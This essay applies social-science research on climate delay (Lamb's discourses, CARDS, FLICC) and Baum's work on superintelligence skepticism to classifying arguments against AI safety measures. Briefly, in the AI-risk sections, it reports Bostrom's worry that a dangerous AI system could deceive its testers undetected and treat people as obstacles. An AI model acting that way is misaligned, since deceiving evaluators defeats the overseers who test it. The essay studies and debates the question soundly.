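# Classifying arguments against acting on AI risk with the research on climate delay

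## What climate delay research is and how it came to be applied to AI

Climate delay research is a branch of social science that studies arguments for doing little about climate change while accepting that it is happening. It grew out of research on climate denial, the rejection of claims that climate change is real, caused by humans or serious. Research on denial owes much to historians of the tobacco industry. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued that artificial intelligence could become the next subject of campaigns like those over tobacco and climate change.

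Someone who makes a delay argument, on climate or AI, accepts that a risk exists but gives a reason to postpone or weaken the response. The term describes only the form of the argument, so the person making it may be sincere and may be right.

### AI risk and what acting on it can mean

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, including loss of human control or human extinction. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass humans. A common worry is that such a system, without any malice, could treat people as an obstacle to its goal. Skeptics reply that nobody will build such a system, that it would not be dangerous, or that the question can wait.

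AI safety work is the research, company practice and public policy meant to reduce this risk, and its measures have very little in common. Governments can pay for research into controlling advanced systems. They can require developers to disclose what they are building, submit it for testing, or pay for the damage it does. They can also try to slow or stop development. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay critical of the preoccupation with superintelligence, lists some of the measures governments have taken up: requirements to share technical information about models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a British state body concerned with extreme risks, and a section of the EU's AI Act on systemic risk.

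An objection to one of these measures often doesn't apply to another, so saying that someone "opposes action on AI risk" rarely describes their position fully. An economist who expects a halt to development to be ruinous may accept liability, which lets the firm decide whether to build but makes it pay for the consequences. Someone who dislikes compulsory disclosure may not object to public research money.

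### The tobacco strategy

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of six large American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed, in December 1953, to fight science with science, as Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) recount in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. The firm's head, John W. Hill, had persuaded them that funding research would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The resulting Tobacco Industry Research Committee opened in 1954 under the prominent geneticist C. C. Little. That year it sent nearly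 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the rest.

The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 document quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Oreskes and Conway (2011) called this method of creating doubt the "Tobacco Strategy" and traced its use well beyond tobacco. They found that some of the scientists who disputed the evidence on smoking later disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

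Acid rain regulation was delayed without anyone having to refute the science. Researchers understood the phenomenon by 1981, according to LitCharts' *Certainty, Doubt, and the Scientific Method*, a study guide to the book. In 1984, the physicists William Nierenberg and Fred Singer, contributing to an official US report, argued that the research did not yet justify government action. The proposed regulations failed, and no comparable law passed until 1990.

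Tobacco companies may not have invented this alone. The sugar industry had set up its own research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* documents.

It is easier to show that the tobacco companies tried to slow regulation than that their campaign succeeded. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry gave heavily to politicians, so policy might have moved slowly even without the campaign. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which they could add or remove a propagandist while keeping everything else the same.

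Scientists in the model choose between a familiar action A, which succeeds half the time, and a newer action B, which in fact succeeds slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε. Each scientist holds a credence, a number between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, scientists above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, while those below 0.5 stick with A and learn nothing new about B from their own trials. All the scientists then update their credences by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbours'. Policymakers run no trials and start with credences below 0.5. They listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who searches the scientists' real results and passes on only those that favour A.

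Small studies often produce such results. If B succeeds 55% of the time and each test consists of ten trials, about one test in four will show fewer than five successes by chance. Across a wide range of settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the falsehood, even though no scientist had fabricated or suppressed anything. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can produce the same effect without meaning to mislead anyone. A simulation cannot show how much of the real delay over cigarettes came from this mechanism, but it does show that carefully selected true statements can be enough to mislead policymakers.

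### From denial to delay

The tobacco industry never relied only on disputing the evidence. It also used arguments that don't require anyone to deny that cigarettes kill. Companies promoted voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing to avoid mandatory rules, though they knew the agreements did not work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, which cites a 1989 planning document created for a major UK-based firm. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor complained that cigarette makers facing lawsuits were arguing that everyone had always known smoking was bad, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

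Climate politics changed in the same way. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) analysed 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs. In the early years, the think tanks attacked climate science and proposed solutions about equally. After 2008, they consistently focused more on attacking solutions. This may be because Democrats had taken both houses of Congress and Barack Obama was promising climate legislation, which gave opponents a serious policy to oppose. The blogs, which were less involved in Washington policymaking, continued to attack mainly the science and scientists, though they also became more interested in policy.

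Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, found that floor speeches in the US Congress from 2021 onwards were roughly five times as likely to challenge climate solutions as speeches in the mid-2000s. Denial continued at a low level, without declining sharply, while these delay arguments became more common.

Some politicians accept climate science but oppose policies such as a carbon tax, and catalogues of false claims about the science are little help in answering them. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) complained that such arguments about policy had received little attention, and set out twelve of them. The conduct of oil and gas producers made the subject more urgent. Since the 2015 Paris Agreement they have presented themselves as committed climate leaders, which Dembicki, Ekberg and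 colleagues (2025), in *The Global Role of the Oil and Gas Industry*, treat as the latest version of a decades-old strategy. Timmons Roberts, a Brown University professor and one of Lamb's co-authors, described the change of mind behind the research in November 2025. According to Mongabay India's *Obstruction tactics delay climate action, says global assessment* (2025), Roberts said "we were wrong" to assume that good science and good policy would lead the way.

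Scholars disagree about where to draw the line between denial and delay. In *Foundations of climate change denial*, a study of 108 books that reject climate science, Jacques and Dunlap (2025) count "policy denial", the claim that measures against warming are ineffective or harmful, as a form of denial. They also point out that an analysis of think-tank documents from 1990 to 1997 had already found plenty of it. On this reading, the move from denial to delay was a change in the proportions of different arguments and in which ones researchers chose to study. If these terms are applied to AI, a person who takes AI risk seriously but thinks a particular licensing law would backfire would be a denier on one usage and a delayer on the other, even though they might be right about the law.

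### Baum's two papers on superintelligence

Baum published both papers in 2018, two years before Lamb and colleagues named the delay arguments. He therefore applied the research on tobacco and climate denial to AI, and using the delay categories for AI goes beyond his work.

The earlier of the two, summarized in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, rests on a distinction between two uses of doubt. People express intellectual skepticism to understand a question better, and they express politicized skepticism publicly to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation. Baum acknowledged that one statement can be both, and took no position on whether the skeptics of superintelligence were right.

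Baum had several reasons to expect politicization. Large corporations were the likely developers of superintelligence and would have a financial interest in avoiding regulation. They could draw on existing skepticism among computer scientists, many of whom remembered the "AI winters", the slumps in funding and interest that followed earlier periods of hype. The uncertainty would also last, because forecasts about superintelligence rest on poorly defined notions of intelligence, whereas climate projections rest on physics that can be demonstrated in a laboratory.

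Baum thought such a campaign could work unusually well because AI differs from tobacco in two further ways. First, many of the people best qualified to assess AI are building it, whereas outside experts assessed the danger of cigarettes. Baum compared this to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow the crop. Second, some AI companies, including Facebook and Google, control channels through which the public gets information, which no cigarette maker did.

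Yet in 2018 Baum found little politicized skepticism. Skeptics were running no advertising campaigns, and most of the argument was civil, with much of it in journals. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni quoted a remark comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent voice of concern, to Donald Trump, he apologized in a postscript. A survey of 45 AGI projects had found only two that dismissed the risks. Baum saw only weak signs of politicized skepticism. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, and a few technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, made light of the danger. Baum treated the executives' motives as conjecture, and noted that a company might prefer to voice concern about superintelligence in order to look responsible and escape regulation, much as polluters advertise their green credentials. These findings predate the commercial boom in chatbots,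 so claims about what companies have done since need separate evidence.

Baum's other paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), discusses how to respond to false claims and why they can be hard to identify. Some are easy to identify, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's statement that he knew of nobody trying to build AGI and that the concept was "barely coherent". Baum responded by pointing to the 45 projects, one of them at Pinker's own university. Most disputes are harder to settle. Bostrom feared that a dangerous system would learn to deceive its testers before they noticed anything wrong, whereas the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected its behavior to reveal the danger first. For any given system one of them must be mistaken, and Baum was willing to call the mistaken view misinformation even though nobody yet knew which it was. This is a very broad use of the word,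 and it doesn't help someone who has to answer the argument now, because the label can be applied only in hindsight. Baum did advise extra caution in using it for claims about superintelligence.

Later writers have made the tobacco comparison less cautiously. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes an "obvious conflict of interest" among AI researchers and technology executives and, in the same passage, mentions the tobacco representatives who assured the public that cigarettes were safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) invites readers to guess which of a set of quotations came from recent commentators on AI regulation and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The resemblance is worth noticing, but a claim that was false about tobacco or fossil fuels may be true about AI.

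### Three questions to keep apart

Anyone who classifies objections needs to ask what kind of argument each one is, whether it is correct, and why the speaker makes it. Take the claim that compulsory safety testing would drive small AI developers out of business. The wording is enough to classify it as an argument that stresses the downsides of acting. Whether it is correct depends on what a test would cost under the rule and whether small firms would be exempt. A start-up founder, an economist who studies competition and a lobbyist for a large company might all make the claim for different reasons, but those reasons would not change the cost of the test.

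Climate researchers have learned, partly from problems in their own research, to separate the type of claim someone makes from whether it is correct. The think-tank study by Coan and colleagues includes claims that contrarians like to make but mainstream experts also make, such as that carbon capture is unproven. In their work on Congress, Coan and colleagues warn that their software can detect a type of claim but cannot, on its own, detect misinformation. Climate models are uncertain, as they point out, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that climate science deserves no trust.

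Motive is even harder to infer from the text. Lamb and colleagues write that delay arguments often contain partial truths, that people may offer them in good faith, and that they aim to identify features rather than motives. But elsewhere in the article, they count a statement as a discourse of delay if it "purposefully" evades responsibility or if it misrepresents more than it clarifies, so a reader who applies those tests has to judge intent and accuracy before assigning a category. Lamb (2020), in *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action*, concedes that it is "not always clear" whether someone who repeats such an argument wants delay.

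Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, argue that words alone cannot show whether a statement promotes inaction, because that depends on who says it and where. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, observes that campaigners can cause delay too, for example by insisting on transformational change and rejecting anything incremental. Researchers who study deliberate obstruction use a different definition and have more to prove. Roberts, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Obstruction*, apply the term "obstruction" only to intentional efforts to slow or block climate policy.

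People can also suspect the motives of those giving the warnings. Noema's essay argues that talk of superintelligence performs "very intentional political work." A reader who accepts this has learned something about the speakers but still has to find out whether the danger is real.

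## The climate classifications and how they were built

Climate researchers use three main schemes to classify arguments against action. Lamb and colleagues sort arguments by the reason a speaker gives for not acting. CARDS, which Coan and colleagues published in 2021, sorts them by the specific claim. FLICC, which the misinformation researcher John Cook put together, sorts them by the error in reasoning.

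### Four questions and twelve arguments

According to Lamb and colleagues, someone who accepts climate change but resists acting on it answers "no" to at least one of four questions. Is it our responsibility to act? Are transformative changes necessary? Is it desirable to cut emissions, given the costs? Is it still possible to cut them? Under each question they list between two and four "discourses", or recurring lines of argument.

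| Question answered "no" | Discourse | The argument | Climate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility? | Individualism | Consumers should change their habits | Yale University, defending its fossil fuel investments, blamed the consumption of fuels rather than their production |
| | Whataboutism | Others emit more, so they should act | Nigel Farage objected to closing British smelters when Britain produces 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide |
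| | The "free rider" excuse | Others will take advantage of whoever goes first | The president of the Australian Young Liberals predicted that if Australia stopped emitting, other countries would emit more |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Technological optimism | New technology will soon cut emissions | The British minister Matt Hancock said people needn't fly less, because electric planes were coming |
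| | Fossil fuel solutionism | The fossil fuel industry is part of the solution | The American Petroleum Institute advertises "cleaner" fossil fuels |
| | All talk, little action | Our targets and record show that we are already doing enough | The British government answered a specific parliamentary question by praising its own record |
| | No sticks, just carrots | Only voluntary measures are acceptable | Germany's Free Democratic Party praised efficiency but refused to prescribe sustainable behaviour |
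| Is it desirable, given the costs? | Appeal to social justice | Climate policy burdens ordinary people | A British Treasury minister said an aviation tax would "hammer hard-working families" |
| | Appeal to well-being | Climate policy threatens basic living standards | A Massachusetts oil lobbyist warned of starvation if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow |
| | Policy perfectionism | Policy must be cautious enough to keep public support | The German economy minister Peter Altmaier defended a low carbon price in the name of social peace |
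| Is it still possible? | Change is impossible | Society cannot reorganise itself on this scale | A *New York Times* opinion article called ending emissions within ten years scarcely imaginable |
| | Doomism | It is already too late | A *New Yorker* opinion article argued that we should admit we cannot prevent a climate apocalypse |

Some of these names, such as "excuse" and "all talk", are accusations that prejudge the argument. Yet free riding is a real obstacle to international agreements, as Lamb and colleagues acknowledge. In a conversation, it would be better to use the scheme's four questions without the names.

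### When a fair point becomes delay

Most of the twelve arguments have a reasonable version, and Lamb and colleagues explain for each group what separates it from delay.

On responsibility, they object to people who set unrealistic conditions for acting, usually that someone else must go first. A board member of a car manufacturer told researchers that a carbon price would not work unless agriculture paid it too. The Irish Farmers' Association suggested that everyone start by driving less carbon-intensive cars. Both may have had a point about the other's emissions, but if each waits for the other, neither will act. Lamb also quotes the far-right AfD group in the German parliament, which calculated that Germany would prevent at most 0.000653°C of warming by meeting its emissions goal in full. Even if the arithmetic were right, the same problem would arise, because almost any country could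 excuse itself with a similar calculation.

Technological optimism is sometimes justified, since renewable energy has spread quickly. Lamb and colleagues count it as delay when the speaker adds a claim the evidence does not support, for example that a breakthrough is imminent or that progress in renewables makes strict policies unnecessary.

Their test for arguments about cost is the most useful, because a listener can apply it without knowing anything about the speaker. The listener checks whether the speaker considers the harm of failing to act, and whether they count the benefits of acting, such as better public health and new jobs. Someone who does neither has counted the costs of a policy without comparing them to anything. The oil lobbyist in the table made a further mistake by describing what would happen if fossil fuels vanished overnight, when the proposal was an orderly transition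 over many years.

Worrying about public support is also sensible. Lamb and colleagues call this worry policy perfectionism only when the speaker gives up on the outreach and public deliberation that might win people over. They are stricter about surrender. They count an argument as delay if it implies that action is impossible, and they make no exception for speakers who are right.

Most of these tests depend on what the speaker left out, so they are risky to apply to a short quotation. A newspaper may quote one sentence from a speech in which a minister discussed the consequences of inaction at length. It is fairer to apply the tests to everything a person has said on the subject.

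People also combine the arguments. Lamb describes supporters of airport expansion in Britain who point out that each airport accounts for only a few per cent of aviation emissions, and then add that flying will soon be clean. If someone answers only the first argument, the supporters can turn to the second.

### Where the twelve came from

The scheme began with Twitter conversations and with politicians who said they understood the science but immediately spoke against climate policies. Lamb and colleagues drew up a first list from their own expertise as social scientists and refined it against documents. They systematically collected written testimony given to the Massachusetts legislature between 2013 and 2018 on climate and clean energy bills. They added selected news articles and other media from Germany, the United Kingdom, Norway and the United States.

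This is a good way to produce a list that people recognise, and the article inspired a comic book, a museum exhibition, a quiz and bingo cards. But Lamb concedes in *A brief history of Discourses of Climate Delay* that it contained no significant empirical research, which is why it appeared as a commentary. The authors did not measure how often people use each argument or whether it persuades anyone, and they said the list might be incomplete. Their method also could not show that the four groups correspond to four attitudes in people's minds. That requires surveys such as the one in *Beyond denial* (Rhodes and Kulin, 2026), which put 48 statements to 1,580 Americans.

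### CARDS: a catalogue of claims

Lamb and colleagues deliberately left out denial and personal attacks on scientists, though they noted that speakers often mix these with delay arguments. CARDS, short for Computer Assisted Recognition of Denial and Skepticism, covers all of them. The original version has five main claims:

1. Global warming is not happening.
2. Humans are not causing it.
3. Its effects are not bad.
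4. Climate solutions won't work.
5. Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable.

These claims have 27 sub-claims and 49 narrower ones below them. Most delay arguments belong under the fourth claim, which includes the sub-claims that climate policies are harmful, that they are ineffective, that clean energy doesn't work and that people need fossil fuels.

Coan and colleagues started from a list of climate myths on the website Skeptical Science and added policy arguments that earlier researchers had described. Three of them then classified small samples of paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs, discussed every decision, and added, merged or reworded categories. They repeated this until the list was stable.

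Undergraduates in a pilot study found the categories hard to apply. The 60 students reached an average kappa of only 0.19, on a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Coan and colleagues replaced the students with 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science who knew the subject well. At least three volunteers classified each paragraph, without knowing who had written it. On practice paragraphs with known answers, they identified the five main claims correctly between 86% and 97% of the time. When a paragraph contained no contrarian claim, however, they recognized this only half the time. Anyone who uses a checklist to look for bad arguments in an opponent's writing runs the same risk of finding some that aren't there.

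The volunteers' work was then used to train the original CARDS software. Its accuracy is usually given as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of paragraphs placed in a category that belong there. Recall, R, is the share of the paragraphs belonging there that the software found. The score is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high, and 1 is perfect. On 2,904 test paragraphs the software averaged 0.79. It scored 0.93 on the claim that carbon dioxide is beneficial. Its scores were lowest on the claims that researchers studying delay most want to count, that climate policies are harmful (0.61) or ineffective (0.59). It missed more than half of the paragraphs calling policies ineffective.

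Even so, it could track broad changes over time, such as the think tanks' turn towards attacking solutions. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims said that climate policies were harmful. Attacks on clean energy followed legislation less closely. They grew over the years and reached their highest share in the second quarter of 2020, even though the cost of renewable energy had fallen sharply. This growth is hard to explain if the critics were responding only to the evidence on cost, though the spread of wind and solar power also gave them more to criticise.

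Coan and colleagues also had funding records for 14 of the think tanks. The more a think tank relied on money from ten major conservative donors, the more of its claims attacked climate science and scientists, and the fewer attacked solutions. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and a correlation cannot show whether donors shaped the claims or chose organisations that already made them.

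### Later versions of CARDS

Software trained on text from think tanks and blogs did poorly on tweets. In *Augmented CARDS*, Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues (2024) tested it on tweets that climate experts had classified, and its F1 score for sorting claims into categories was only 0.44. They retrained it to work in two stages, first detecting contrarian tweets and then classifying their claims. This raised the score to 0.54, which is still low. They then used the new version on more than five million climate tweets from the second half of 2022. Over half of the contrarian claims were conspiracy theories or attacks on people involved in climate science and policy, so a list of policy arguments alone would have missed most of the claims.

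Researchers later used large language models to classify claims. In *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight*, Allaham, Lokmanoglu and colleagues (2025) gave 16 general-purpose models the CARDS instructions and asked them to classify paragraphs by main claim. The older CARDS software outperformed several of the best-known models, including GPT-4o. But when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on the volunteers' classifications, for about $107, it outperformed CARDS. On articles circulating on social media, this version was about as reliable as two experts with more than 20 years in climate communication.

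For their study of speeches in the US Congress, Coan and colleagues revised the categories as well as the software. They separated arguments for continuing to use fossil fuels from attacks on climate solutions, and attacks on scientists from attacks on science, which makes seven main claims instead of five. The new software can also find several claims in one paragraph, which the old version could not do. A small language model with extra training reached an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a larger model that cost about ten times as much to run. (They averaged these scores differently from the 0.79 of the original study, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.)

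Those models are now well behind the best available, and disagreement among people about the right answers is probably a bigger difficulty than the software. The 12 coders for the Congress study had all taken a semester-long class on climate obstruction, yet their agreement was only 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. An expert had to settle 510 of the 2,151 paragraphs. A model's high score on labels like these partly reflects agreement with that expert.

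Coan and colleagues also matched each of Lamb's twelve discourses to a claim in the revised CARDS. For example, they matched doomism to "It's too late to fix it" and individualism to "Individuals are responsible". Some of the matches are rough. The appeals to social justice and well-being both correspond to the claim that policy harms vulnerable people, which suggests that the two appeals are hard to distinguish. The "free rider" excuse is matched to the claim that policy harms competitiveness, although a country can lose business abroad without anyone exploiting its restraint.

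### FLICC: a catalogue of reasoning errors

FLICC is older than the other two schemes. In 2007 the blogger Mark Hoofnagle suggested that people who deny climate change, evolution or the link between HIV and AIDS all use the same five tactics. Two public health researchers, Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee, developed the idea in a journal article two years later. Cook (2020), in *A history of FLICC*, recalls looking for an acronym in 2013 for a workshop with young climate campaigners. The first attempt began with "Fake experts, Unrealistic expectations, Cherry picking", and Cook started again when it became clear what the letters were going to spell. The final version stands for:

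- **Fake experts:** presenting unqualified people or institutions as credible sources.
- **Logical fallacies:** drawing a conclusion that does not follow from the premises.
- **Impossible expectations:** demanding an unrealistic degree of certainty before acting on the science.
- **Cherry picking:** selecting data that support a position and ignoring the rest.
- **Conspiracy theories:** alleging a secret plan, for example to hide the truth.

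Cook has since expanded the list to about thirty techniques, including moving the goalposts (asking for more evidence after receiving the evidence requested) and slothful induction (ignoring relevant evidence when drawing a conclusion).

These errors are often hard to see because the faulty step goes unstated. To expose it, Flack, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*, write the argument out as premises and a conclusion and check whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If not, they add a premise that would make the conclusion follow, then examine all the premises for errors.

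Some people argue that governments should not adopt a particular policy because it would barely affect the climate. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion follows only if a policy must solve the whole problem to be worth having, and hardly anyone would defend that assumption if asked directly. Flack and colleagues class this argument as an impossible expectation. They had to widen the definition to include it, because the original covered only demands for scientific certainty. In their analysis, the argument that one country should not cut emissions while developing countries do too little has the same fault. It also assumes that every country should meet the same standard.

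They applied the method to 46 of the claims in the original CARDS, using up to 20 real paragraphs for each, and found at least one reasoning error in every claim. In 42 of them, the error lay in an unstated premise. *How to use critical thinking to spot false climate claims*, published in The Conversation, describes an earlier exercise in which all 42 claims examined also contained errors.

A perfect score like this should raise some doubt about the method, and it should carry less weight when judging arguments about policy. Flack and colleagues analysed only arguments with definite conclusions and replaced any that claimed only that something was probable. The test therefore excluded careful critics who say, for example, that a policy will probably cost more than it is worth. They also dropped claims with too few example paragraphs, including the claims that carbon capture is unproven and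 that nuclear power is good, both of which many mainstream experts accept.

The unstated premise may also be true. For the argument that climate policy is harmful because it raises energy costs, Flack and colleagues supply the premise that action costs more than the effects of climate change. This is an oversimplification when applied to all climate policy, but it might be correct for one badly designed subsidy, and an economist could produce the figures. So the method is most useful for finding the next question to ask. Once the premise is stated, the speaker can defend it, qualify it or drop it.

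Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation*, trained a model to recognise 12 of these errors, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.73. It identified every case of fake experts in a test of 256 passages. Its F1 score was only 0.53 on slothful induction, which is hard to spot without knowing what evidence the speaker ignored. People sorting arguments by hand have the same problem, because without knowing the field they can recognise an attack on a scientist's character but can't tell when a speaker has left out the most important study.

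### Two replies to Lamb and colleagues

Paul Stern, who had worked with three of Lamb's co-authors, welcomed the list but described three ways that campaigners for climate action also delay it. He found two of them in the article.

Stern described three ways of causing delay and attributed two of them to the article by Lamb and colleagues. One was insisting on transformative change. Small steps are easier to take, and because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long, a cut made now is worth more than the same cut later. Lamb and colleagues had suggested that small steps crowd out large ones. Stern replied that this is a question for research, and that small steps sometimes lead to large ones, as the gradual spread of solar panels had begun to change whole energy systems. Another was suspicion of emissions targets. A target achieves little alone, but campaigners, investors and insurers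 can hold a government or company to it. The third, which Stern did not attribute to the article, was concentrating on adapting to climate change, which can make the danger seem smaller and uses money that could have gone towards cutting emissions.

Stern's criticism adds three items to the list, but its more basic point is about how arguments are classified. Calling a measure "non-transformative" and counting support for it as delay requires knowing which measures work and whether modest ones get in the way of ambitious ones. Two people who both want fast action can disagree about that, and each could then accuse the other of delay.

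To show why context matters, Pflieger and De Pryck compared an oil-producing country with one rapidly giving up fossil fuels. Both might praise new technology in almost the same words, but the oil producer may want an excuse to keep drilling, while the other country is describing its plan. Similarly, someone who raises the effect of climate policy on poor communities may want to stop the policy or make it fair enough to succeed. Pflieger and De Pryck feared that a single label for such different positions would let people dismiss any criticism of climate policy as delay. They also noticed that many of the article's examples came from right-leaning politicians and vested interests in rich countries, which is weak support for its claim that these arguments recur across all kinds of speakers and settings.

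Lamb agreed that this was fair and that an appeal to social justice means something different coming from an oil executive than from a community leader. Lamb also hoped to see research on how people can judge intent and context in everyday discussions.

### Choosing a scheme

Suppose an official argues that a carbon tax in their country would achieve nothing because the country produces one per cent of the world's emissions. In Lamb's scheme, this argument is whataboutism, which is an argument about responsibility. In the revised CARDS, it falls under "Other countries' emissions". In FLICC, it is an impossible expectation, because it requires one country's tax to make a visible difference to the planet.

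Lamb's four questions are most useful for talking to the official, because they show where the disagreement lies. If the official already accepts that emissions must fall and that a tax would be affordable, there is no point in arguing about either. A researcher who wants to know how often legislators say such things, and whether they say them more often before a vote, needs the narrow categories of CARDS and software to apply them. FLICC is best for preparing a reply, because it identifies the step in the argument that fails. If it shows that no step fails, the objection deserves an answer on its merits.

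Lamb's questions need the least change to fit objections to AI safety work, because responsibility, cost and feasibility come up in disputes over almost any risk. Of these questions, the one about transformative change needs the most care, for the reason Stern gave. The claims in CARDS are about glaciers, carbon dioxide and wind turbines, so an AI version would need a new list, built the same way, by reading real texts and revising the categories until different people can apply them consistently. FLICC applies to any subject, but the user first has to write out the whole argument and know enough about AI to judge whether the unstated premise is true.

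## Checking whether the categories hold up when tested

Anyone preparing a reply has reason to ask whether the four groups that Lamb and colleagues proposed reflect four separate attitudes. If they did, a person who wanted other countries to cut emissions first would probably accept the other arguments about responsibility too, and might have no complaint about costs. Researchers have since tested this with surveys. Others have applied the scheme to parliamentary debates, where they can compare politicians' arguments with the outcomes they wanted.

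### One attitude where the scheme has four

The most direct test is a German study, *The Psychology of Climate Delay*. The researchers wrote one statement for each of the twelve arguments and asked people to rate their agreement from 1 to 6. The first sample was 403 people, mostly university students. For the second, a survey company recruited 966 adults to resemble the German population.

Between the two surveys, the researchers reworded eleven of the statements because some had not captured the intended argument. For "change is impossible", they had first written only that people would not change enough to stop the climate crisis, which a despairing campaigner might accept. They replaced this with the statement that effective climate protection conflicts with our way of life and so cannot be achieved democratically.

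They studied the answers with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers vary together and so may share an underlying attitude. Nobody can observe the attitude directly, so researchers infer it from the correlations. If there is only one attitude, and everything is on a standard scale, the model for each statement is:

answer = λ × attitude + remainder

Each statement has a loading, λ, which is the correlation between the answer and the attitude. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in the answer that the attitude accounts for, and the rest comes from everything else, including careless answers. If two statements have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, the model predicts that answers to them will correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Researchers look for loadings that come close to reproducing all the correlations at once, and they add more attitudes if one is not enough.

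Lamb's scheme implies four attitudes, each underlying its own group of statements. This model failed in both samples. In the first, the calculation gave doomism a negative variance, which is impossible because variance is an average of squares. Removing doomism did not fix the model. In both samples, the supposed attitudes overlapped too much for the calculation to separate them, and the overlap was greatest between responsibility and costs. People who thought others should act first also tended to think climate policy would do harm.

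The researchers then used the answers from the second sample to determine the number of attitudes. They dropped individualism and "all talk, little action", which had little connection with the other statements, and then technological optimism, which fitted poorly. A single factor explained 43% of the variance in the remaining nine statements. If all nine loadings were equal, each would be about 0.66, and any two answers would correlate at about 0.43. The nine arguments have something in common, but more than half of the variation was specific to individual statements, so someone's view of one argument is only a rough guide to their view of another.

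Factor analysis does not reveal what the common element is. The researchers interpret it as a defensive attitude towards ambitious climate action that justifies leaving things as they are. Some people may instead agree with whatever a survey says. But the researchers had already removed 56 people who gave the same answer to long runs of questions, and the result for individualism also counts against this explanation. The individualism statement drew the most agreement in the second survey, yet agreement with it did not vary with agreement with the others. A general dislike of climate policy would explain the pattern better, since someone who dislikes a policy has reason to welcome any argument against it.

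The researchers also asked about 24 climate policies, ranging from expanding the railways to banning new oil heating. People who agreed more with the nine statements tended to support these policies less (a correlation of roughly −0.57). Their average agreement explained about 32% of the variance in support, while scores for Lamb's four groups, which used all twelve statements, explained 27%. The nine statements were much worse at predicting what people did. They explained about 7% of the variance in emissions from people's diets and less than 1% of the variance in collective action, such as joining a protest.

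The link with policy support is strong for a survey of this kind, but it is partly to be expected, because people who oppose climate policies are likely to accept the usual arguments against them. The single factor also needs to be confirmed in a new sample, because the researchers used the same 966 people to find it and to measure its link with policy support.

The number of attitudes may depend on the questionnaire. *Delay Means Death*, a study of 1,038 people in Poland and the United Kingdom, found a similar structure of beliefs in both countries. *To Deny or to Delay*, a conference paper by Wojcik, Cislak and colleagues that appears to describe an earlier stage of the same research, reported seven broad beliefs. The German study could not have detected a separate attitude behind any single argument, because it used only one statement per argument and detecting a factor requires several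 answers that vary together. The seven beliefs could also have one general attitude behind them, so the two results may be compatible, though neither supports exactly four categories.

Lamb's four groups can still be a sensible way to sort arguments, even if the same people use arguments from more than one group. It would be a mistake to treat the groups as types of people, or to assume that someone who objects to the costs has no doubts about responsibility. If that person gets a good answer about costs and moves straight to what China is doing, this need not be a trick, because they may have held both views from the start.

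### Delay arguments that go with support for action

Three of the twelve statements dropped out of the German analysis. One was that each person is responsible for sufficiently reducing their own emissions, and Germans who agreed with it had slightly lower-carbon diets (a correlation of −0.14 with dietary emissions). Those who agreed with either of the other two, technological optimism and "all talk, little action", tended to take more collective climate action and make more effort to persuade friends and family. The researchers suggest that these two statements may appeal to hopeful people, who think the problem can be solved and are willing to help.

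The wording of the statements may also explain this result. An oil company that talks about personal responsibility may be trying to draw attention away from its own emissions. The German statement on individualism didn't mention this motive, so someone who wants strict rules for oil companies could consistently agree with it. Similarly, a short statement of technological optimism can easily leave out the unsupported claim that, for Lamb and colleagues, turns optimism into delay.

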